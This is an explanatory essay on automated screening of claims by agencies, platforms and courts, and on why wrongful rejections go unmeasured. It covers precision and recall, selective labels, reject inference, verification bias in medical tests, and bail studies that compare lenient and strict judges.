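# Automated Screening of Claims and the Errors It Hides

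## How claims are screened before a human decides

Insurers, benefit agencies, online platforms and courts receive more claims than their staff can examine, and many now use software to choose which ones a person will look at. A claim is a request or complaint that someone with authority is supposed to decide, such as a pension application, a bill sent to a health insurer, a lawsuit, or an appeal against the removal of a social media post. Adjudication is deciding a claim on its merits and the evidence, and the adjudicator is the person who does this, whether a judge, a hearing officer, a caseworker or a medical reviewer. The gate is the screening stage before adjudication. Admitted claims are those the gate passes to an adjudicator, and rejected claims are those it refuses, closes or leaves unread.

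Agencies and courts screen claims before a human decides them because human attention is scarce. US government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). As of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and an estimated 7% died waiting. When claims to state unemployment offices surged during the pandemic, the share of payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%. After foreclosure filings in Miami-Dade County, Florida, rose from about 9,500 to more than 121,000, the court hired case managers to screen files before a judge saw them. *Managerial Courts*, by Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, describes many such arrangements and reports that court administrators now talk openly about rationing "judicial attention".

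A decent argument for screening is that time spent on hopeless claims delays good ones, and delay does harm. The Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw, writing about American disability benefits, treated delay as a kind of error spread over time, because someone with a good claim is, while waiting, in the same position as someone the agency has wrongly refused. In *How Much of What Quality?*, Mashaw (1980) added that the people with the strongest claims lose the most by waiting. Screening that removed only bad claims would help nearly everyone else in the queue.

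### Five kinds of gate

The bluntest form of screening is outright rejection, in which software refuses a claim and nobody at the institution reviews it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, keeps banks of images that its reviewers have already judged to break its rules, and its systems automatically remove new copies. Those systems removed an AI-generated nude image of an American public figure that a Facebook user had posted, then automatically closed the user's appeal. The user had to go to the Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, to get an answer from a human. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) upheld the removal, so the rejection was correct even though nobody at Meta had read the appeal.

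Other institutions refuse claims automatically, and a human sees the case only if the applicant appeals. Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) receives more than 700,000 applications a month for pensions, maternity pay and other benefits. Its software decided 2% of applications in January 2021 and 45% in December 2022. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024), drawing on government audits, reports that the software refused more than 800,000 applications in 2022, while the appeals board received 50,464 appeals against automatic decisions, equal to about 6% of the refusals. Some of the other applicants went to court instead, and the automatic refusal stood for those who did neither.

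In a third design, software ranks the claims without refusing any, and staff work down from the top until they run out of time, leaving the rest unread. Meta handles user reports of harmful posts roughly this way. It ranks them by signals that include how widely the post is spreading and how serious the suspected violation is, and the system closes any report that nobody has reviewed within 48 hours. In one Oversight Board case, a post had been online for nearly two years before anyone reported it, the report expired unread, and Meta later agreed that the post broke its rules. The cut-off in such a system depends on how many reviewers are on shift and how many reports came in that day, so nobody has to choose it.

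The fourth kind of gate closes a claim because a document is missing or a deadline has passed. The most familiar example is the default judgment, in which a defendant who does not answer a lawsuit in time loses without a hearing. The unread claim in this case is the defence, which may have been a good one. Engstrom and colleagues report that court staff who are not judges may enter these judgments in many American jurisdictions. In federal court, a clerk may do so when the plaintiff asks for a fixed sum of money.

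The last kind of screening routes a claim to a track with less scrutiny. Dozens of American jurisdictions sort civil cases at filing into "simple", "standard" and "complex" pathways, each with its own timetable, limits on the exchange of evidence, and requirements for settlement talks. A slip-and-fall case goes to the simple track and a product liability case to the complex one. A claim on the simple track has technically been admitted, since a judge remains in charge of it. Routing still counts as screening here because a brief enough look can miss what a full one would have found, and the effect on the claimant is then much the same as if the claim had been refused. Engstrom and colleagues largely accept pathways because time saved on simple cases can go to hard ones, provided the parties can argue that the track does not suit their case. Many newer systems allow this.

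### What goes into a gate and what comes out

The oldest part of automated screening is a set of rules. The Brazilian software compares each application with social security law, government databases and the applicant's own answers, and it can read scanned documents. It then grants the claim, refuses it or sends it to staff. An INSS spokesperson told the news site Rest of World that each automated decision is based on specified legal criteria. That may well be true, but the software can still make many mistakes if it applies those criteria to wrong information. Federal auditors found incomplete, invalid or inconsistent information in more than 24 million entries for individuals in the main employment and contributions register.

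The application form for maternity pay asks whether the applicant has taken leave from work, and answering "no" is enough to trigger an automatic refusal. According to the auditors whose report Nicolás and Sampaio analysed, applicants could easily read the question as asking whether they had left work for good. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and the software issued 51,883 of them. The auditors thought applicants would not have misunderstood the question if a person had helped them fill in the form.

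A second ingredient is a score, typically from a statistical model trained on past cases, that estimates how likely each claim is to be valid, fraudulent or urgent. The institution then sets a threshold or works through the claims in order. The score can also depend on things other than the claim's merit. In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in India posted on Facebook that the Taliban had announced the reopening of girls' schools. Two human reviewers mistook this for praise of a terrorist organisation. The post then entered a queue that Meta uses to find its own wrongful removals, ordered by a priority score. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) lists factors behind that score, including the sensitivity of the topic, the probability that the removal was a mistake, the number of views the post might get, and the identity of whoever posted it. Of these,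 only the probability of a mistake relates to the claim's merit, while the rest concern how much a mistake would matter, or to whom. Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers on the queue, and the post's score was too low for any of them to reach it.

The newest addition to screening is a language model that reads the claim file. So far, the well-documented uses mostly help adjudicators. In Colorado, adjudicators of unemployment claims must decide whether someone lost a job through no fault of their own, and the worker and employer often disagree. Magesh and colleagues built a system that reads both accounts, suggests points to follow up and drafts questions. The adjudicator edits the questions and makes the decision. In a randomised trial on real past cases, staff liked the tool, and its questions were much better than those in the agency's historical files. That comparison alone would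 have made the tool look effective, but adjudicators who used it did no better and worked no faster than those without it under the same test conditions.

A screening aid can become a gate with little technical change. If a model labels some files as raising no open questions, and staff stop reading those files, the model has become a gate, possibly without anyone having decided that it should. Los Angeles Superior Court has announced a project that comes close to this, using AI to automate staff attorneys' check of whether a default judgment is warranted. An error there could harm the absent defendant, who is the person least likely to notice it.

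### Two errors, one of them quiet

A valid claim is one that a competent adjudicator with the full evidence would grant. A gate makes a wrongful admission when it passes an invalid claim and a wrongful rejection when it rejects a valid one.

The definition is less clear than it looks, because competent adjudicators can disagree about whether a claim is valid. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted a video, reportedly AI-generated, that impersonated a woman and showed her underwear in a few frames. Meta's software flagged it but did not prioritise it for human review. Two users reported it and one of them appealed, but still nobody reviewed it. When the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta's own experts decided that the video could stay up for adults. The Board then ruled, in *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, that it had to come down. That ruling binds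 Meta, but reasonable reviewers had reached the opposite conclusion, so it is debatable whether the original report was a valid claim. Mashaw pointed out that disability runs along a continuum while decisions are yes or no, so an error about someone close to the line does society little harm and an error about someone far from it does a lot. The most serious wrongful rejections are therefore of claims that any competent reader would have accepted.

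The two errors also differ in who finds out about them. When the software wrongly admits a claim, it goes to an adjudicator, whose job is to notice that it is weak and turn it down. The mistake is then on record, and all it has done is waste some time. Usually nobody reviews a wrongly rejected claim. Only the claimant can object, and they may not know that anything went wrong. Brazilian applicants, for example, often receive a refusal without the register extract behind it, so they cannot check whether the software relied on a record with a wrong date or a missing job.

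An error signal is any later event that shows a decision was wrong, such as a successful appeal, an audit finding or a harmful outcome. Ordinary work produces these signals when a claim is wrongly admitted, but somebody has to make a special effort to produce them when a claim is wrongly rejected. In the bundle of cases that included the American image, a user had also reported an explicit AI-made picture resembling an Indian public figure. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours and then closed the appeal. Meta concluded that it should have removed the picture only because the Oversight Board had picked that case, and the Taliban post was restored for the same reason. Whether an outside tribunal picks a particular user's case is a matter of luck, and a company cannot estimate an error rate from the cases picked.

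This imbalance also puts pressure on the people who run the screening to make it stricter. Adjudicators complain about the weak claims that reach them, but complaints about good claims that were screened out come only from the claimants, if they come at all.

### What a manager can see

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims in a year. Its gate admits 4,000 and rejects 6,000. Adjudicators read the 4,000 admitted claims and find 3,000 valid and 1,000 invalid. To keep things simple, assume the adjudicators are always right.

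The manager can calculate two encouraging figures from this. The workload has fallen by 60%, because staff read 4,000 files instead of 10,000. And three out of four of the files they read deserve a grant. This second figure is the gate's precision, the share of admitted claims that turn out to be valid:

precision = 3,000 ÷ 4,000 = 75%

A claimant would care more about recall, the share of all valid claims that the gate admits:

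recall = 3,000 ÷ (3,000 + valid claims among the 6,000 rejected)

The manager can fill in every number except the last, because no adjudicator has read the 6,000 claims. The precision figure doesn't help, because it would be 75% whether the gate had turned away a handful of valid claims or thousands.

The idea that agencies have to look for such numbers is much older than the software. Lawyers traditionally relied on each person's right to a hearing and an appeal to expose errors and keep decisions accurate. Mashaw argued from the 1970s onwards that this does not work well enough in mass adjudication. Engstrom and colleagues, who build on his work, give three reasons. The cases people appeal are not a representative sample of the cases decided. A biased adjudicator may look reasonable in any single file. And where one side knows how to use its procedural rights and the other does not, as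 with landlords and tenants, appeals mostly correct the errors that hurt the stronger side. Mashaw proposed instead that agencies continuously measure the quality of their decisions across the whole caseload, an approach Magesh and colleagues call a "managerial" conception of due process.

In 1980, Mashaw estimated how much an agency should spend on accuracy, using disability benefits as his example. An average claim was worth about $30,000, and the agency spent less than $500 deciding it. A procedural change that made decisions 1% more accurate would save an average of $300 per claim, enough to justify raising the administrative budget by 60%. He then criticised his own calculation. A wrongful grant costs taxpayers $30,000, but after a wrongful denial the money remains in the public purse. The loss is how much more the claimant needed it, which can't be priced. He therefore favoured concentrating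 on clear errors, which do the most damage and are also the cheapest to find. He found nothing in the programme's law that convincingly showed whether wrongful grants or wrongful denials are worse in doubtful cases. An agency that judges its screening by precision and workload in effect treats wrongful admissions as worse, since each one lowers precision, while neither measure counts the valid claims that were rejected.

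## Why the outcomes of rejected claims are missing

The manager in the example could not calculate recall because nobody had read the 6,000 rejected claims. Statisticians have several methods to estimate it from the 4,000 claims that adjudicators did read, but each relies on an assumption that the agency cannot check against its own records.

Let S = 1 if the gate admits a claim and S = 0 if it rejects it. Let Y = 1 if the claim is valid and Y = 0 if it is not. P(Y=1|S=1) then means the share of admitted claims that are valid, which is the gate's precision, and P(Y=1|S=0) means the share of rejected claims that are valid. The valid share of all claims is an average of the two, weighted by how many claims fall on each side of the gate:

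P(Y=1) = P(Y=1|S=1) × P(S=1) + P(Y=1|S=0) × P(S=0)

In the example the gate admits 40% of claims, and 75% of those are valid, so

P(Y=1) = 0.75 × 0.4 + P(Y=1|S=0) × 0.6

The remaining unknown could be anything from 0 to 1, and the manager's records would look the same. With records of ten million claims instead of ten thousand, the manager would know the precision almost exactly but still know nothing about the claims that nobody read.

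Computer scientists say such data have selective labels, meaning the true answer is recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, illustrates this with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. The gap also makes it hard to test a replacement for the current screening process because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the system that people want to improve. A new process might let through many claims that the old one rejected, and the true answers for those claims are not on record.

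The unknown share of rejected claims that are valid lies between 0 and 1, which gives a worst-case interval for the valid share of all claims. If no rejected claim is valid, that share is 0.75 × 0.4 = 30%. If every rejected claim is valid, it is 30% + 60% = 90%. The width of the interval is P(S=0), the share of claims that the gate rejects, so a gate that rejects 95% of claims leaves an interval 95 percentage points wide. Recall equals 30% divided by the valid share of all claims, so in this example it could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

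The statistician William Cochran used worst-case intervals for surveys with missing answers in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often so wide, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski revived the idea. His *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989) showed that knowing an outcome's lowest and highest possible values is enough to put limits on its average, even when some outcomes are missing for unknown reasons. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends starting with the widest interval because it requires no assumption about why the data are missing. An interval from 30% to 90% is little use for running an agency, but it shows how much of any narrower estimate comes from assumptions.

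### Two agencies with identical records

Suppose two agencies both have the manager's figures. At agency A, 60 of the 6,000 rejected claims are valid, and at agency B, 1,200 are.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims among the 4,000 admitted | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Valid claims among the 6,000 rejected | 60 | 1,200 |
| Valid share of all claims | 30.6% | 42% |
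| Recall | 98% | 71% |

Agency A rejects one valid claim in 50, and agency B rejects two in seven. Both managers see the same workload and the same precision, so neither can tell which of these error rates their agency has.

A manager who measured recall using only the admitted claims would always get 100%, because every valid claim in that group was admitted. The same mistake can easily enter a comparison between groups. Equality of opportunity, a common test of fairness, checks whether a gate has the same recall for different groups, such as men and women. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, proved that the gap between groups is always zero if the analyst counts only accepted people. Measured this way, a gate that admitted 98% of men's valid claims and 71% of women's would pass. They also showed that, for other fairness measures, software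 trained to shrink the gap among accepted people can do so without shrinking the real gap.

Compliance documents could have the same flaw. The EU's AI Act calls for appropriate levels of accuracy in high-risk systems. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures computed only from observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most.

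### Estimating from similar claims

The most common fix is to predict the outcomes of rejected claims from those of similar admitted claims, which statisticians call imputation. Suppose the manager sorts the 10,000 claims by how well claimants documented them.

| | Well documented | Poorly documented |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 3,600 | 6,400 |
| Admitted | 3,200 | 800 |
| Valid among those admitted | 2,880 (90%) | 120 (15%) |
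| Rejected | 400 | 5,600 |

If rejected claims are valid as often as admitted claims with similar paperwork, then 90% of the 400 rejected claims and 15% of the 5,600 are valid. That makes 360 + 840 = 1,200 wrongful rejections, so the manager concludes that recall is 71%.

Weighting gives the same answer. The gate admitted one in eight of the poorly documented claims, so each admitted claim in that group counts as eight. It admitted eight in nine of the well-documented claims, so each of those counts as nine-eighths. The weighted total of valid claims is 120 × 8 + 2,880 × 9/8 = 4,200, which is 1,200 more than the adjudicators found.

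Both calculations assume that, among claims with similar paperwork, the gate's choice had nothing to do with validity. That would be true if the gate had picked 800 of the 6,400 poorly documented claims by lottery. But perhaps a clerk phoned the claimants and let through the 800 who gave a convincing account. The other 5,600 claims would then be less likely to be valid than the 800, and the true number of wrongful rejections might be nearer 60. If the clerk had instead favoured claimants who could afford a persistent lawyer, the number might be well above 1,200. The manager can't tell from the file which of these happened, because nobody wrote down why the 800 were let through.

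Lenders have long faced this problem, because they see repayments only from people they lend to. Their attempts to infer the missing outcomes are called reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) concluded that reject inference is difficult and improves credit scoring only modestly. Correcting how a lender evaluates its scoring model was more promising, and raised profit by about 8% when the lender used the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept.

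Loans granted without scoring give some idea of how different rejected applicants can be. The German lender Kreditech granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that those loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of loans to applicants who had passed the scoring. Kreditech accepted about 69% of its other applicants, so if the unscored group was typical of everyone who applied, the people it normally rejected would have defaulted at a little over three times the rate of those it accepted. The application forms would have shown some of that difference, but a lender without the 1,967 loans would have had to guess how much.

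### Limiting how much unrecorded facts can matter

An analyst who doubts that similar claims are equally likely to be valid can instead assume that their validity rates differ by no more than a certain amount. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops a general method based on this assumption. The analyst sets limits on P(Y=1|S=0) − P(Y=1|S=1) among claims with the same recorded facts, and the method returns a range for recall or any other measure the analyst wants.

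Suppose the manager assumes that the share of rejected claims that are valid is within 10 percentage points of the share for admitted claims with similar paperwork. Then between 80% and 100% of the 400 well-documented rejections are valid, and between 5% and 25% of the 5,600 others. This gives 600 to 1,800 wrongful rejections and a recall between 63% and 83%. The range is much narrower than 33% to 100%, but only because of the documentation figures and the 10-point limit, which the manager chose.

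The method may be more useful in reverse, to find how large the difference would have to be before a conclusion failed. Rambachan and colleagues call this the breakdown level. They applied it to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, where a credit score looked more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and calculated how strong the unrecorded influences would have to be for that gap to vanish. In the manager's case, the conclusion that recall is at least 70% fails if rejected claims are just 1.4 points more likely to be valid than similar admitted ones. The conclusion that recall is at least 50% holds until the difference reaches about 31 points. The manager could therefore defend the 50% figure to an auditor but should probably not cite the 70% one.

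Information from outside the agency can also narrow the range. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those. According to national statistics, the rate for all such women is about 2%, so the rate among the untested half must be roughly 1%. Adding this constraint to a fuller model of each woman's risk made the model's results more plausible. A benefit agency could do the same arithmetic if it knew what share of its applicants were entitled to the benefit. Public-health researchers measure how common a disease is without relying on who happened to get tested, but few agencies are likely to have a comparable measure of entitlement.

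### Rules that admit nobody

Imputation, weighting and the limits of Rambachan and colleagues all need some admitted claims that resemble the rejected ones. A rule that rejects every claim of a certain kind leaves none. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder, among other charges, may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges release nobody in that group, the chance of release is zero, and the weight for each case, one divided by that chance, is undefined. A prediction model will still produce a number for such a defendant, but only by extrapolating from people accused of other offences.

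The maternity-pay question in Brazil had much the same effect. The software approved nobody who had misread the question and answered "no", so an analyst could not learn from approved applications how often a "no" came from someone entitled to the benefit.

Fully automated gates are particularly awkward here. A program with no random element treats identical claims identically, so no rejected claim can be compared with an identical one that was admitted. If the program uses only recorded facts, however, it cannot have rejected a claim for an unrecorded reason, which removes the main worry about imputation. People sometimes treat similar claims differently, which makes comparison possible, but often for reasons that nobody recorded. A queue that staff work through until time runs out is a partial exception, since on a quiet day they reach claims that they would leave unread on a busy one.

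De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the strictness itself as evidence. They reasoned that if everyone who handles a certain kind of case rejects it, the rejections are probably correct, and an analyst can record the cases as true negatives. Their method first trains a model to predict the human decision. If the predicted chance of admission is very low (below 5% in their tests), the method treats the rejection as correct. Weighting can then handle the remaining cases.

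They tried this on reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. The method made almost no difference to measured accuracy on the real data, probably because staff had confidently screened out few calls. It made a large difference on a partly artificial version of the data, in which the researchers had set the answers so that the confident rejections were correct. The experiment therefore shows that the method helps when the experts are right, but it cannot show how often they are right.

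*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that experts may also agree because they share false beliefs or biases, and that observed data alone cannot rule this out. It suggests checking whether the inferred agreement falls unevenly on different demographic groups, though it does not treat this check as conclusive. Agreement among adjudicators who reached their views separately is at least some evidence that their decisions were right. When software refuses thousands of maternity applications over one badly worded question, its perfect consistency is no evidence that the refusals were right.

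### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers faced this problem decades before it had its current name. They measure a new test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a more reliable test, such as a biopsy. Usually only patients who test positive on the new test get the biopsy, so the data tend to leave out patients whose disease the new test missed. Researchers call the resulting error verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

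*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Based on the biopsies alone, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Doctors call this figure sensitivity, which is the same as recall.

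The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were a random sample. On that assumption, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer (50/75 × 100), as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans (5/40 × 400). Sensitivity falls to 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The corrected figure depends heavily on those 5 missed cancers. Cronin and Vickers calculated that sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found 2 cancers, 87% if they had found 1, and 100% if they had found none. A study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, having found no missed cases among the patients it checked. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. An agency that reopened a few dozen refusals and found nothing wrong could likewise report a figure that one wrongful refusal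 would have lowered sharply.

Many researchers did not notice the bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors had not recognised. Another review found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain why doctors leave so many negative results unchecked. When a scan shows no suspicious spot, there is nothing to take a biopsy from, and it would be unethical to put low-risk patients through a dangerous procedure to complete a dataset. Some researchers use a gentler check instead. In a study of whether a simple movement test can rule out a broken elbow, patients who failed the test were due an X-ray and those who passed were due a phone call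 a week or so later. Staff broke the protocol and X-rayed 181 patients who had passed. Using those X-rays, de Groot and colleagues found that a pass was less reliable than the original study had reported, and fell short of the 97% that doctors wanted. An agency that takes a claimant's silence as a sign that the refusal was correct is relying on something much weaker than that phone call.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, November 2026) shows that the bias can do more than exaggerate a model's accuracy. The study concerns acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm it by passing a tube into the arteries (catheterisation), and only in patients they already suspect of having it. Using data from one hospital's emergency department, the researchers trained three models on heart tracings (ECGs) from visits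 that led to catheterisation, to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits after which patients had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and checked who suffered a major cardiovascular event within 30 days.

The study measured the models' performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among the 2,437 catheterised visits and 0.381 to 0.478 among the untested ones, which is worse than guessing. Untested patients whom the models rated as safer therefore tended to be in more danger.

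Schubert and colleagues trace this to the way doctors choose whom to test. Doctors seldom order catheterisation for a patient with a normal-looking ECG unless something else, such as a blood result, is alarming. The tested patients with normal-looking ECGs are therefore unusually ill, while most untested patients with similar ECGs had nothing else wrong. As a result, a model given only ECGs learns to treat a normal-looking one as a warning sign.

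To test this, the researchers trained further models on a Chinese dataset of 18,909 patients, all of whom had their arteries examined. Models for three kinds of heart attack ranked the untested American patients reasonably well (0.680 to 0.709). A model for unstable angina, which sometimes leaves no trace on an ECG, scored 0.310.

The results fit the explanation, but the comparison is imperfect. The first three models learned to predict stents and bypasses, which cannot be counted among patients who never had the examination, so the researchers used 30-day events instead. The angina model also ranked 30-day events the wrong way round among catheterised patients (0.402), so some of its failure probably comes from the change of outcome.

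In a simulation where the researchers knew every reason for testing, weighting by the ECG signal alone left the score unchanged at 0.378. Adding the clinical information that had prompted the tests raised it to 0.638. An agency could make the same correction only if it had recorded everything that influenced its gate.

### Answers nobody can have and answers nobody has paid for

Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from observing the outcome. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can see whether that person would have come back to court if released. Researchers can learn something about defendants as a group by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, but they can't learn what a particular jailed defendant would have done.

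Outcomes are also missing for many patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Shen, Huang and colleagues studied 2,497 such patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026). For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another medical crisis had occurred, before anyone could see whether the patient would recover. Three to five specialists reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery had treatment continued. Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as informed opinion, not outcomes. Training their model to agree more closely with the specialists generally made it less accurate on the patients whose outcomes were known, and no further data about the 1,429 could show whether the loss of accuracy was justified.

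Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish between an answer that exists but is hidden and one that comes to exist only if the decision-maker accepts the case. For a rejected claim, the answer is usually hidden. Refusing a claim doesn't change whether a woman left work to have a baby, or whether an insurance policy covers an operation. The agency doesn't know the answer because it has not paid anyone to look, and it could still pay an adjudicator to review the claim, or a random sample of such claims. Brazil's social security institute could, for instance, phone some of the applicants who answered "no" and ask what they had understood by the question.

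Loans fall in between. Kreditech could not find out whether a particular person it had rejected would have repaid. It could learn about such people as a group by lending to some of them, at the cost of extra defaults.

An agency can't put off a review indefinitely, because evidence gets lost. An employer may close and its payroll records disappear, witnesses may forget what they saw, and some claimants will die before the review. Once enough evidence is gone, a claim that an adjudicator could have settled in an hour is as hard to resolve as the question of what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

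## What bail decisions reveal when judges differ

Researchers have studied selective labels more closely in bail than almost anywhere else. Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge is legally required to base this decision on a prediction of whether the defendant would return to court and, in most states, whether they would commit another crime. Courts never learn how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But they tend to give each case to whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and researchers can use the differences between those judges to learn about some of the missing outcomes.

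Bail decisions have the same pattern of missing data as automated claim screening. Court records show which released defendants disappeared, but not which jailed defendants would have come back. Unlike a screening system, a bail judge examines and decides each case, and the criminal charge goes ahead whether or not the defendant is in jail. Bail researchers can't reopen a case to find the missing answer, as an agency could with a screened-out claim, so they have had to learn what they can by comparing judges.

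### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method for this called contraction. Suppose a court divides 2,000 defendants between two judges by lottery. The lenient judge releases 900 of her 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 800 of his, and 110 fail to appear. The court wants to know whether software that predicts failures to appear would choose better than the strict judge.

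The analyst starts with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, because the court knows whether each of them appeared. The software gives each person a risk score, using only facts that were on file at the bail hearing. The analyst then removes the 100 people with the highest scores, as if the court had jailed them. That leaves 800, the same number the strict judge released. If 50 of the 100 had failed to appear, 90 failures remain, compared with 110 among the people the strict judge released.

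| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge, then software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Failed to appear | 140 | 110 | 90 |
| Came back to court | 760 | 690 | 710 |

The strict judge did better than chance at choosing which additional people to jail, but worse than the software. That judge jailed 100 more people than the lenient one and avoided 30 failures. Jailing 100 more at random would have avoided about 16, and jailing the 100 chosen by the software would have avoided 50. The analyst did not have to guess any outcomes to make this comparison.

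The comparison depends on defendants being assigned to judges by lottery. If the strict judge had been given more dangerous defendants, his extra failures would prove nothing about his judgement. The comparison also does not test the software alone, because the lenient judge had already jailed 100 people, perhaps for good reasons that were not recorded in the file. If lenient judges were unusually good at spotting people who would abscond, some of the credit would belong to them.

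Contraction cannot test a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge, because the analyst can only remove people from the group that judge released. Software that released 950 people would have to release at least 50 of the 100 whom the judge jailed, and the court has no outcomes for them. Contraction is still good at showing what would happen if the court jailed more people.

The two caseloads give an estimate of how many people the strict judge jailed needlessly. Because cases were assigned by lottery, both groups of 1,000 should contain about the same number of people who would come back to court if released. The lenient judge's group contains at least 760. The strict judge released only 690 such people, so he must have jailed at least about 70 others who would have come back. If everyone the lenient judge jailed would also have come back, the number would be about 170. From the strict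 judge's records alone, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 200, so the comparison halves the range.

An agency could do the same arithmetic if it assigned claims to its screeners at random. Suppose one screener admits 500 of 1,000 claims and adjudicators find 300 of them valid, while another admits 400 of 1,000 and adjudicators find 270 valid. The second screener has then rejected at least about 30 valid claims, and the agency can work this out without reopening any files. It would not know which claims those were, and it would learn nothing about valid claims that both screeners would reject.

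Often the only way to learn the effects of a more lenient rule is to try it. Kentucky did so with a programme that released people arrested for low-level offences automatically and without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Failures to appear rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

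### New York's judges and a risk score

The best-known study of this kind is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). The 2017 working paper that first reported the work covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return, so "crime" in the study's New York results means failure to appear. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records, then tested it on cases not used in training.

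The model gave the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest a 62.6% chance of failing to appear, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, so the model was roughly right about them, even though the judges might have known something reassuring that was not in the file.

A judge might still release such people knowingly, out of reluctance to jail anyone. To test this, the researchers compared judges who worked in the same courthouse on the same day of the week in the same month, and divided them into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If judges ranked defendants by risk as the model did and differed only in how cautious they were, the second group would have jailed the riskiest people whom the first group released. All of the second group's extra detentions could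 have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did. The rest were people whom the model rated as safer.

The second group's extra detentions reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. By contraction, detaining the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have reduced failures by 20.1%, and a 9.9% reduction would have required detaining only 2.8 percentage points more defendants, instead of 6.6. The researchers also checked whether special skill among the lenient judges explained the result and concluded that it did not.

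Those figures all come from outcomes that courts recorded, but the study's headline figures rely partly on estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a policy that ranked every defendant by predicted risk and released the safest, including many whom judges had jailed. In the published version, this policy could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The researchers had to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done from the behaviour of similar defendants who were released, so the figures could be wrong if judges had good but unrecorded reasons for jailing people.

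The researchers tested how much this could matter and found broadly similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges had seen. That makes the headline figures more believable, but they are less certain than the contraction results, which showed that stricter judges could have chosen better whom to jail. The evidence about needless detention is weaker because the claim that New York could have jailed 41.9% fewer people depends on how jailed people would have behaved if released.

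The gains were smaller in a national dataset of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties, where "crime" included rearrest. The simulated policy reduced crime by 18.8% at the same release rate, or detention by 24.5% at the same crime rate.

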